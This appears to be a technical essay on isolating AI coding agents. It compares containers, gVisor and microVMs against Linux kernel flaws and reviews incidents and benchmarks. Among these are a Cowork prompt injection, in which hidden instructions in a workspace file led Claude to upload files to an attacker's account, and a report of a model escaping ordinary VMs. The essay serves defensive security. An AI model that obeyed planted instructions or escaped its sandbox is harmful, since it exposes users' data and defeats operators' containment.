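InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) gives the disclosure dates for those two. Fragnesia's date comes from the University of Cologne's security notice on Dirty Frag (2026), which adds that Fragnesia needed kernel fixes beyond those for Dirty Frag. Most of the other dates are from the Wisconsin tracker and may be later than the first disclosure. For example, the tracker dates Copy Fail to 18 May, 19 days after its disclosure.

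#### Dirty Frag

Hyunwoo Kim discovered Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that, like Copy Fail, let an ordinary user alter the page cache and become root. The Record reports that Kim published a working exploit after an agreement to delay disclosure collapsed, and that Dirty Frag also lets attackers escape from containers.

Kubernetes is a system for running containers on many machines. Edera's *Dirty Frag* reports that containers with the default seccomp setting could reach both the RxRPC and IPsec flaws on a default cluster in Amazon's Kubernetes service. Edera sells a competing isolation product, so it has an interest in this conclusion. *Dirty Frag* also notes that the RxRPC flaw doesn't require a user namespace, which implies that the IPsec flaw does.

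The evidence on the IPsec flaw conflicts. *Dirty Frag*, a post by ShivamNayak11 for Declaw, which sells Firecracker sandboxes, reports that an exploit for this flaw gave root in a Docker container with seccomp on and exposed host files, while in a Firecracker microVM it gave root only inside the guest. But Docker lists unshare, the usual call for creating a user namespace, among the calls its default profile denies. If the exploit needs a new user namespace, the filter should have stopped it, and the post doesn't explain why it didn't.

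#### Bad Epoll

Epoll lets a program wait for events on many files and connections at once. Node.js depends on it, so a filter that blocked epoll would stop npm from running. The Bad Epoll bug can be triggered from inside Chrome's renderer sandbox, so Docker's far more permissive filter offers no protection. An administrator can unload the modules that contain Copy Fail and its variants, but epoll is a core part of the kernel, so the only remedy is to install the fix.

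Such errors can survive for years. A single change in 2023 introduced two timing errors into about 2,500 lines of epoll code. Anthropic's Mythos model found one, but Chung found the other, Bad Epoll, and reported it on 17 February 2026. The first proposed fix was inadequate, and a correct one reached the main kernel only on 24 April. Bad Epoll affects kernels based on version 6.4 or later that lack the fix. The Wisconsin tracker lists it and Copy Fail as the two flaws that attackers have actively exploited.

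#### How much the count proves

Not every flaw in the table threatens a container. Changing traffic control rules requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, which a default Docker container lacks, so pedit COW probably couldn't be exploited from inside one. Many of the others are exploitable only if the host has loaded, or can load, the relevant module.

A total count of kernel flaws is even less informative. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found about 3,500 Linux kernel CVEs in the two years to May 2026, compared with 11 across five sandbox engines. Many of the kernel CVEs concern drivers or features that a sandbox never exposes, and most have no known working exploit. Google's kernelCTF programme, which pays researchers for working exploits, gives a better idea of the danger. Chung counted roughly 130 vulnerabilities that researchers had exploited there.

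### What a VM puts in the way

If the hostile package exploits Dirty Frag or Bad Epoll in a microVM, it takes over the guest kernel. That kernel has its own page cache, so altering a cached file doesn't affect the host's copy. To escape the VM, the package has to attack the VM monitor or KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs VMs using processor features.

Agache and colleagues argue that this interface is much simpler than the one an ordinary kernel offers. They compare Firecracker with QEMU, the monitor that many earlier projects used:

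| In 2020 | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | More than 1.4 million | About 50,000 |
| Emulated devices | More than 40 | Network, disk, serial port and part of a keyboard controller |
| Main language | C | Rust, which prevents many memory errors |

KVM adds about 120,000 lines in either case. These figures are from 2020. Andronchik and Lokhmakov put Firecracker at 85,000 lines in 2026, which is still small but larger than its designers described.

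Firecracker also gives the guest a virtual disk instead of direct access to files on the host, because file systems are large and complex. A desktop agent often needs to work on files in a host folder. If its VM shares that folder directly, the host must handle requests to open, rename and delete files, so the interface is wider than Firecracker's.

### How much host kernel code each design runs

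A narrower interface doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of kernel code the host runs. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) measured which host kernel code ran for an ordinary Linux process, a container, Firecracker and gVisor. They ran four small workloads for ten minutes each, covering computation, networking, memory and file writing. They recorded which lines of the host kernel ran, then excluded those that ran just as often on an idle machine.

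| Setup | Lines of host kernel code that ran | Share of the 806,318 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 63,163 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.6% |
| Container | 90,595 | 11.2% |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.3% |

Firecracker caused the host kernel to run about 15% fewer lines of code than a container did, but over 20% more than an ordinary process did. gVisor, which is designed to keep programs away from the host kernel, used slightly more of it than a container did. If lines of code measured risk, moving the agent from a container into a microVM would help only modestly, and moving it into gVisor would not help.

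But these workloads were harmless programs. Hostile code in a container can choose from hundreds of system calls and pass unusual arguments, so it can reach far more kernel code than a benchmark does. In a microVM, it can influence the host only through the monitor and KVM. Anjali and colleagues warn that their measurements only hint at security, and that stronger claims would require richer workloads and a measure of all the code an attacker could reach.

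The study also shows that Firecracker uses host functions much less often than the container does. In the memory test, the container called the kernel's main memory-mapping function more than a million times, and Firecracker called it 3,741 times. Firecracker calls it to manage the VM's memory as a whole, while the guest kernel handles the program's individual requests. A hostile program in the guest therefore has much less control over how the host uses that function.

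However, Firecracker used roughly 6,000 lines of KVM code in the computation test, and the container used almost none of it. A VM therefore exposes some host code that a container normally doesn't.

#### Newer measurements

Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined five sandbox products for AI-generated code in May 2026. They recorded the system calls that each product's monitor or runtime made to the host while a short Python data-analysis script ran 100 times. They also read the filters and searched public records for flaws that could allow an escape, including potential escapes nobody had demonstrated:

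| Engine | Type | Different host calls during the test | Calls its filter allows | Escape flaws published in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 8 | Not counted | 1 |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 13 | 55 | 2 |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 25 | No filter | 0 |
| gVisor | Kernel in an ordinary process | 41 | 84 | 0 |
| runc | Container | 62 | No filter | 4 |

The microVMs made fewer kinds of host call than gVisor or the container, so their interface to the host is narrower in normal operation. The list of calls the filter allows matters more after an attacker has taken over the monitor. In 2020 Anjali and colleagues found that Firecracker's filter allowed 36 calls, so the list has grown by about half since then.

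The container in this comparison comes from Daytona, which starts containers in Docker's privileged mode. This mode turns off the default seccomp filter and AppArmor profile, so the figures don't describe a default Docker container. They do show that a product can remove both layers with one setting.

The zeros in the last column also mean different things. gVisor had three published flaws in those two years, but none allowed an escape. libkrun had no published flaws, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov think this is probably because few people have looked. The project has no fuzzer, a tool that searches for flaws by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs.

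### Whether it has to be a VM

*Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud* (Williams, Koller and Lum, 2018) accepts that a narrower interface to the host improves isolation, but denies that narrowing the interface requires virtualisation. Moving parts of the kernel, such as the network code, into an ordinary process can also narrow it. Agache and colleagues cite a measurement by Williams and others that supports this. Virtualised programs called fewer host kernel functions than ordinary programs, but programs that carried their own operating system functions as a library called fewer still.

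gVisor follows a similar approach, which puts most flaws in the host's system calls out of the agent's reach. Its lack of published escape flaws in those two years is a point in its favour. The argument from kernel flaws is therefore really an argument for a separate kernel, which can run in a VM or in an ordinary process. A VM has two advantages over gVisor. It runs an ordinary Linux kernel, so more programs work in it, and the processor helps to enforce its boundary.

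### Flaws in the VM boundary

Januscape is a flaw in KVM itself and had been there for 16 years, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, says it affects Intel and AMD machines with nested virtualisation, which lets a VM run other VMs. A public exploit could crash the host from inside a guest, and some reports claimed that a complete takeover was possible. A container was the safer choice in this case, because unprivileged containers can't start VMs of this kind and so can't reach the flaw.

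An agent's VM seldom needs to run other VMs, so an operator can usually turn off nested virtualisation, which is sometimes on by default. In May, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that arrakis, a sandbox product based on Cloud Hypervisor, had nested virtualisation turned on and let ordinary programs in the guest use KVM.

Januscape is also a reason to keep some restrictions inside the VM. To use it, an attacker must supply a new guest kernel or make the existing one load a module. A hostile package with full root privileges can do either immediately. A package that has no capabilities and runs under a filter that blocks module loading would probably have to exploit the guest kernel first.

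V4bel's *ITScape* describes a 2026 flaw in KVM on ARM processors that let a guest escape to the host. Kim, who also discovered Dirty Frag, reported and fixed it.

VM monitors have also had serious flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov originally noted that Firecracker had no published escape flaw, but two appeared in 2026. One was a memory error in its support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. Firecracker's designers wrote in 2020 that they had left out PCI because typical users didn't need it, so the flaw was in code that the project added later. The other was in the jailer, the program that confines Firecracker, and could let an attacker overwrite files on the host.

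Cloud Hypervisor's first published escape flaw followed in May 2026, in its virtual disk code. According to the official advisory, an attacker could use it to take over the host. Nobody had published a complete exploit for either of the two memory errors, but both were in device code that a guest can reach.

### A capable model against a VM

In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026), the security company Trail of Bits reported that a cyber-capable OpenAI model escaped an ordinary QEMU/KVM machine three times but did not escape Firecracker in the time given. The company concluded that an off-the-shelf VM can no longer contain a modern agent of this kind. The security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed this conclusion, introducing it with the words "It won't work" in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

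Trail of Bits still advises using VMs, with a monitor that has few features, such as Firecracker, and a Linux distribution that delivers fixes quickly. A capable agent can find a flaw that the kernel's developers have fixed but an older distribution has not, and write an exploit for that particular machine. Trail of Bits also recommends giving the agent no more network access or credentials than it needs, monitoring it, limiting its running time and starting each task in a fresh environment.

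Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* agrees that Firecracker presents a smaller target than QEMU, but points out that both depend on KVM in the host kernel. The model had frozen the host while attacking Firecracker, even without escaping. Edera proposes a small separate hypervisor, so that the host's security doesn't depend on the whole Linux kernel. It sells one and says a Trail of Bits audit found no high-priority problems. An audit is useful evidence, but it isn't the same as a test against a model that can search for flaws for hours.

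#### How quickly the fixes arrive

Evidence from outside this test also supports faster patching. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor generally released a fix the same day they announced a flaw. Products built on these engines could take far longer to adopt it. In May 2026, arrakis hadn't updated Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025, so its users didn't have the fix for that May's escape flaw.

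A VM also gives the operator more to update, because the guest kernel, the monitor and the host kernel can each need fixes. Amazon handles this for Lambda by replacing a host's entire software image instead of updating programs one by one. It also replaces each program's VM after at most 12 hours. A developer with one long-running VM on a laptop has to arrange these updates separately.

#### What remains of the argument

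The Trail of Bits result weakens the claim that a VM guarantees containment, but it doesn't justify going back to a shared kernel. A model that can find new flaws in a monitor can also look for them in the kernel, where a container exposes far more code. Even an ordinary VM is a considerable obstacle to a hostile package that relies on known kernel exploits.

The choice of VM matters almost as much as the decision to use one. A current Firecracker release with few devices and no nested virtualisation offers much better protection than QEMU with its usual features on an outdated host. Filtering the monitor's syscalls and dropping its privileges remain important because monitors have exploitable flaws. The argument also applies only to attacks through the kernel, and a VM does not protect credentials that the user shares with it.

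### What a VM costs

An ordinary VM can take seconds to start. Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker started running the customer's program in less than 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MB of memory. A single server could create up to 150 microVMs per second. These figures are from 2020 and apply to a minimal guest kernel.

Starting a VM in 125 milliseconds was still too slow for some Lambda requests, so Amazon keeps a small pool of VMs that have already started. The pool's size depends on how many new VMs Lambda needs each second and how long each takes to start. At 125 milliseconds, the pool needs one spare VM for every eight new ones per second.

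A coding agent can usually keep one VM for a whole session and run hundreds of commands in it, so the VM only has to start once. The startup delay matters more if every command gets a new VM. Sandlock, which uses the host kernel, adds only about 5 milliseconds to a command.

Memory matters most to companies that run many small sandboxes. A server with 1 TB of memory can hold about 8,000 Lambda programs of 128 MB each. At 5 MB per VM, Firecracker's overhead would be about 40 GB, or 4% of the server's memory. An agent's VM may need several gigabytes for compilers and tests, but those tools need memory in a container too. A VM needs extra memory partly because it has its own kernel and page cache, while containers can share cached copies of the same files.

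Once a program is running, the slowdown depends on what it does. In the tests by Anjali and colleagues, Firecracker matched the host in computation and network bandwidth. A small network message took 371 microseconds round trip from a Firecracker guest, compared with 149 from a container, because it had to pass through both the guest's and the host's network code. The extra fifth of a millisecond would hardly affect a package download, but it could noticeably slow a program that exchanges thousands of small messages.

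Companies that rent their servers may face another problem. Firecracker needs KVM, which an ordinary cloud VM offers only if the provider allows nested virtualisation, the feature behind Januscape. Amazon avoids this by running Lambda directly on physical servers. Smaller companies can rent physical servers too, or use gVisor, which can work without KVM.

#### What security software can no longer see

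Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch processes and files for signs of an attack. When Anthropic introduced Cowork, customers' security teams asked why this software couldn't see what Claude was doing. Anthropic explains that the VM appears to the software as a single opaque process. The boundary that keeps hostile code away from the host also prevents the host's security software from inspecting what happens inside the VM.

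If the hostile package ran directly on the developer's machine, security software there might notice a test run that searches for credentials. In a VM, the credentials may be absent, but security software on the host also can't see the package damaging the project or contacting a suspicious server. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork but acknowledges that reading them afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. A company could also install security software inside the VM, but an attacker who took over the guest kernel could disable it.

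Poor visibility was also one of Anthropic's reasons for moving local MCP servers out of the VM, where they were harder to audit. Another was that updates to the VM could break the software the servers depended on.

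## Which layer contains which failure

Suppose the developer moves the test run into a VM and keeps the inner restrictions. npm and the tests run under an ordinary account with no capabilities, with no_new_privs set, in their own namespaces and under a seccomp filter. On the host, the VM monitor runs under similar restrictions, as Firecracker does. The hostile package can still do harm if one of these parts has a flaw or a bad setting. The table shows what each layer would do in five such cases:

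| Failure | Seccomp filter | Dropped capabilities and no_new_privs | Namespaces | VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kernel flaw behind a call that the filter refuses | Stops the attack | Stop it only if the flawed code requires a capability | Don't stop it | Limits the damage if the filter has a gap |
| A kernel flaw behind a call that the filter allows | Doesn't stop it | Stop it only if the flawed code requires a capability | Don't stop it | Keeps the damage inside the guest |
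| A flaw in the VM monitor | On the monitor, limits which host kernel code the attacker can reach | On the monitor, leave the attacker an ordinary account | Around the monitor, hide most host files | Has failed |
| A VM that is given too much of the host | In the guest, can block the way to the shared files | In the guest, can block the way to the shared files | Can hide the shared files from the tests | Doesn't protect what it shares |
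| Data sent out through a permitted channel | Can't distinguish the transfer from normal traffic | Don't affect it | Help only by hiding the data or removing the network | Protects only data kept outside it |

### A kernel flaw behind a refused call

If the package contains an exploit for a flaw in io_uring and the filter blocks io_uring_setup, the call fails before the kernel creates a ring. Without a ring, the exploit can't reach the flaw, even on an unpatched kernel. The other inner layers would not have stopped it, since any ordinary user can create a ring.

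Dropping capabilities can have the same effect if the flawed code requires one of them. For example, the traffic control code containing the pedit COW flaw requires CAP_NET_ADMIN. This works only if a filter or kernel setting also stops the package from regaining the capability in a new user namespace.

The filter works only if it covers every route to the flawed code and is active. Docker's argument check for Copy Fail missed socketcall, and Codex installs no filter when network access is unrestricted. If the agent runs in a VM, such a gap exposes only the guest kernel at first.

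### A kernel flaw behind an allowed call

Node.js needs epoll, so any filter that lets the tests run leaves the Bad Epoll flaw reachable. In a VM, a package that exploits the flaw takes over only the guest kernel, but it still gets access to the project files, any tokens stored in the VM and whatever the host shares with the VM. Deleting the VM afterwards removes the package's changes to the guest but doesn't recover stolen data.

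Once a flaw is known, a new filter rule can sometimes block the route to it, as Docker's rules did for Copy Fail. Before the disclosure, nobody had a particular reason to block that socket family. The VM is useful because the operator doesn't need to know in advance which part of the kernel is faulty.

### A flaw in the VM monitor

If the package takes over a Firecracker process that the jailer has confined, it still can't open the developer's credentials, because they aren't in that process's file system. To take over the host, it has to exploit another flaw, in host kernel code that the monitor's filter lets it reach.

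The package does get access to everything the monitor legitimately uses, including the guest's disk, its network connection, and any shared folder the monitor serves.

The restrictions on the monitor do much less against a flaw in KVM, such as Januscape, because KVM runs in the host kernel. The guest can trigger such a flaw without the monitor making a forbidden system call. Restrictions inside the guest, such as a filter that blocks module loading, are more useful against these flaws.

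Seccomp is available only on Linux hosts. Cowork's local VM uses Apple's Virtualization framework on a Mac and Microsoft's Hyper-V on Windows, so it depends on Apple and Microsoft to confine the monitor. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) also lists QEMU with KVM, which a model escaped in the Trail of Bits test.

Anthropic describes the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor as dependable across its products. This operating experience is useful, but it doesn't show how well a monitor's filter contains an attacker who has taken over the monitor. The case for these outer restrictions rests mainly on their design.

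### A VM that is given too much of the host

On 23 July 2026 the security company Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, in which weak settings inside Cowork's local VM and a broad shared folder together exposed files on the host Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the exposed files included SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and cloud credentials.

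The finding contradicts Anthropic's statement that the VM could see the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder, but that "nothing else on the host is visible". This may have been true for the agent's ordinary commands, but in the researchers' test, root in the guest could reach any file available to the logged-in Mac user.

#### How the researchers and Anthropic judged it

Accomplish AI treated SharedRoot as a sandbox escape. Oren Yomtov, the company's principal security researcher, stressed that the agent had read and written files far outside the connected folder without a permission prompt. The company estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed while running Cowork locally.

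Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label that bug-reporting programmes generally use for useful findings that don't require a fix. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reports that Anthropic released no specific patch, although the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, calls the issue partly mitigated.

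None of these articles gives Anthropic's reasons. One argument for its decision is that the attack needed hostile activity inside the VM and a Linux flaw that already had a fix in mid-June. The hypervisor did not fail. But a user who had connected one folder could reasonably expect the rest of the Mac to stay out of reach, because Anthropic had promised that in its description. Updating the guest kernel would have blocked this attack but left the broad share exposed to the next kernel flaw.

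The estimate of 500,000 users measures possible exposure, not theft. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), an analysis by another security company, found no confirmed case of attackers exploiting the flaw. Accomplish AI had demonstrated it on its own Mac but had not established whether it also affected Windows. SOCRadar recommended securing local installations and replacing any credentials that might have been exposed, but advised against treating SharedRoot as a widespread remote attack.

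#### What the inner layers could have done

The proposed mitigations are ordinary inner-layer settings. The researchers recommended disabling unprivileged user namespaces in the guest, restricting file sharing and giving Cowork's background service stricter mount protections. SOCRadar also recommended a seccomp policy that blocks unnecessary namespace creation and a rule against automatically loading unused kernel modules.

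Cowork did have inner layers, including the two seccomp filters in simonw's January report, but their presence was evidently not enough.

SOCRadar considers the broad share the most consequential part of the design. Narrowing the share is a better first step than hardening the guest, which blocks only some of the ways an attacker can become root there. A narrower share protects the files left out of it however the attacker gets root.

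A desktop agent needs the user's files to do its work, however, so its VM has to share some files with the host. Inner layers matter most here. If gaining root in the guest gives access to the user's documents or keys, the settings that stop an ordinary process from becoming root protect the host's data.

Security software on the host can also help in this case, even though it can't see inside the VM. The stolen or altered files are on the Mac, so SOCRadar advises monitoring for unexpected changes outside the connected folders during Cowork sessions.

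#### Replacing the shared folder with requests

Cowork's cloud sessions don't mount the user's disk directly. Instead, the desktop application checks each file request against the folders the user has connected. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that a session can't reach the computer while the application is closed. Gaining root in the cloud sandbox therefore doesn't give access to the rest of the disk, although a mistake in the application's checks could. The user also gives up some privacy, because Anthropic's servers process any local file that Claude opens.

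Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* presents the move as a way to keep tasks running when the computer is off and to offer Cowork on the web and phones. It doesn't mention SharedRoot.

Some users can still switch to the local VM in the settings, but those with Anthropic's newer combined interface for chat and Cowork can't. On the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, tasks that users started on their own computers before 6 October still run there. Harmonic Security reported in September that cloud sessions were off by default on Enterprise plans, so companies are among those most likely to depend on the local VM's settings.

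### Data sent out through an approved domain

The security company PromptArmor found a different weakness in Cowork soon after its release. Files could leave the VM through a domain that Anthropic had approved, while every part of the sandbox worked as designed. Willison reported the finding, and Apostol (2026) covered it on 16 January in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

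Cowork allowed network traffic only to a list of domains. The list included api.anthropic.com because Cowork needs Anthropic's service to function. That service also accepts file uploads from anyone with an API key, a secret code that identifies their Anthropic account.

In the attack, a file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with that key. The proxy let the request through because the destination was on its allowlist, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

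None of the four layers, with its usual settings, would have stopped the theft. Claude had permission to read the files and use the network. A program makes the same system calls whether it sends an ordinary request to Anthropic or uploads a stolen document, so a seccomp filter can't distinguish the two. The VM kept the rest of the computer out of reach, but the stolen files were ones the user had put inside it.

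#### The revised proxy

Anthropic first responded by announcing changes to the VM, according to Apostol. It then added a proxy inside the VM that intercepts and inspects requests to Anthropic's service. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the session token that Anthropic issued to that VM, so requests using an attacker's key are rejected. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

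Anthropic put this check in the VM because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's program. A process running as root in the guest could tamper with the check. Cloud sessions avoid this risk by keeping their proxy outside the sandbox.

Anthropic concluded that allowlisting a domain gives access to every function on it. By that standard, the revised proxy solved the problem for only one domain. When Pluto Security examined the local VM in March 2026, the proxy inspected only traffic to Anthropic's service. It let encrypted connections to GitHub, npm and PyPI through without reading them. All three sites also accept uploads from account holders, so a hostile package that could reach them might use them in a similar way.

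For the developer's test run, the simplest protection is still to cut off network access before the tests start. If a task needs a connection throughout, a proxy that can read encrypted requests, such as Sandlock's, could allow downloads from the package server and block uploads.

Better models reduce the risk of prompt injection. According to Harmonic Security, Anthropic's tests with its safeguards active found no successful prompt injections against Claude Opus 5 and a success rate of 0.3% against Claude Fable 5. Those safeguards protect against hidden instructions that the model reads, but they don't control the code in an npm package, which can make its own network connection once the test suite starts.

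Network rules can also miss some of an agent's tools. Anthropic warns that Cowork's limits on network traffic don't apply to its web search and web fetch tools or to MCP servers, so an administrator has to restrict those separately.

### Red Hat's benchmark

In July 2026 Red Hat tested a microVM and a policy sandbox, separately and together. It ran the coding agent OpenCode with the model Gemma4-31b in three pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. All three used the same container image and agent settings, but their protection differed:

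- The first pod ran in a microVM based on Kata Containers, with no filtering of network destinations.
- The second ran in Nvidia's OpenShell on the shared host kernel. OpenShell applied Landlock, a seccomp filter, no_new_privs and a proxy that allowed connections only to the model's server.
- The third ran OpenShell inside the microVM.

One attack tried to send the agent's environment variables, which included API keys, to a server elsewhere in the cluster. In practice, hidden instructions in a proposed code change might cause a model to do this. Red Hat ran the command directly instead, so the test measured the sandboxes and not the model's resistance to such instructions.

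The other attack used Copy Fail to try to alter a marker file in the container image. Red Hat then started an ordinary container from the same image on the same machine. If the marker had changed there too, the attack had crossed the boundary between containers. Red Hat cleared the machine's page cache between tests so that one couldn't affect the next.

The microVM alone stopped Copy Fail but allowed the data transfer. OpenShell alone blocked the data transfer, but Copy Fail changed the marker file and the change appeared in the fresh container. The combination stopped both attacks.

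Red Hat reports one result for each of the six tests and doesn't say how many times it ran them. Repetition matters less here than in a test of a model's behaviour, because the proxy follows a fixed rule and Copy Fail works reliably on an unpatched kernel. The choice of attacks matters more, because each one targeted a weakness that Red Hat had already identified in one of the products. The results therefore don't show how often either product would stop attacks in general.

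Red Hat also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells OpenShift, the platform used in the test, which includes the microVM feature. It also offers a joint AI product with Nvidia, which makes OpenShell. Red Hat published its configuration files and scripts, so others can repeat the test.

Red Hat is too pessimistic about filters in its explanation of the OpenShell result. It argues that blocking the kernel's encryption sockets would break programs that depend on them for secure connections. Docker has blocked those sockets by default since it responded to Copy Fail, and the widespread failures it had to fix came from blocking socketcall. An updated filter or security module could probably have stopped this exploit in the second pod, but not an exploit of a similar flaw that nobody had yet discovered.

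The exploit failed in the microVM because the pod's files came through virtiofs, a system for sharing files with a VM, which didn't give the guest access to the host's page cache. The attack never took over the guest kernel, so the test didn't show whether the VM would have contained an attacker who had. Cowork's local VM also used virtiofs, and the problem there was how much of the Mac it shared.

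The data leak from the first pod doesn't show that a VM needs OpenShell in particular. Kubernetes has its own network policies, which can limit which destinations a pod can contact. Red Hat did not test a microVM with such a policy. That combination might have stopped both attacks without a policy sandbox inside the VM.
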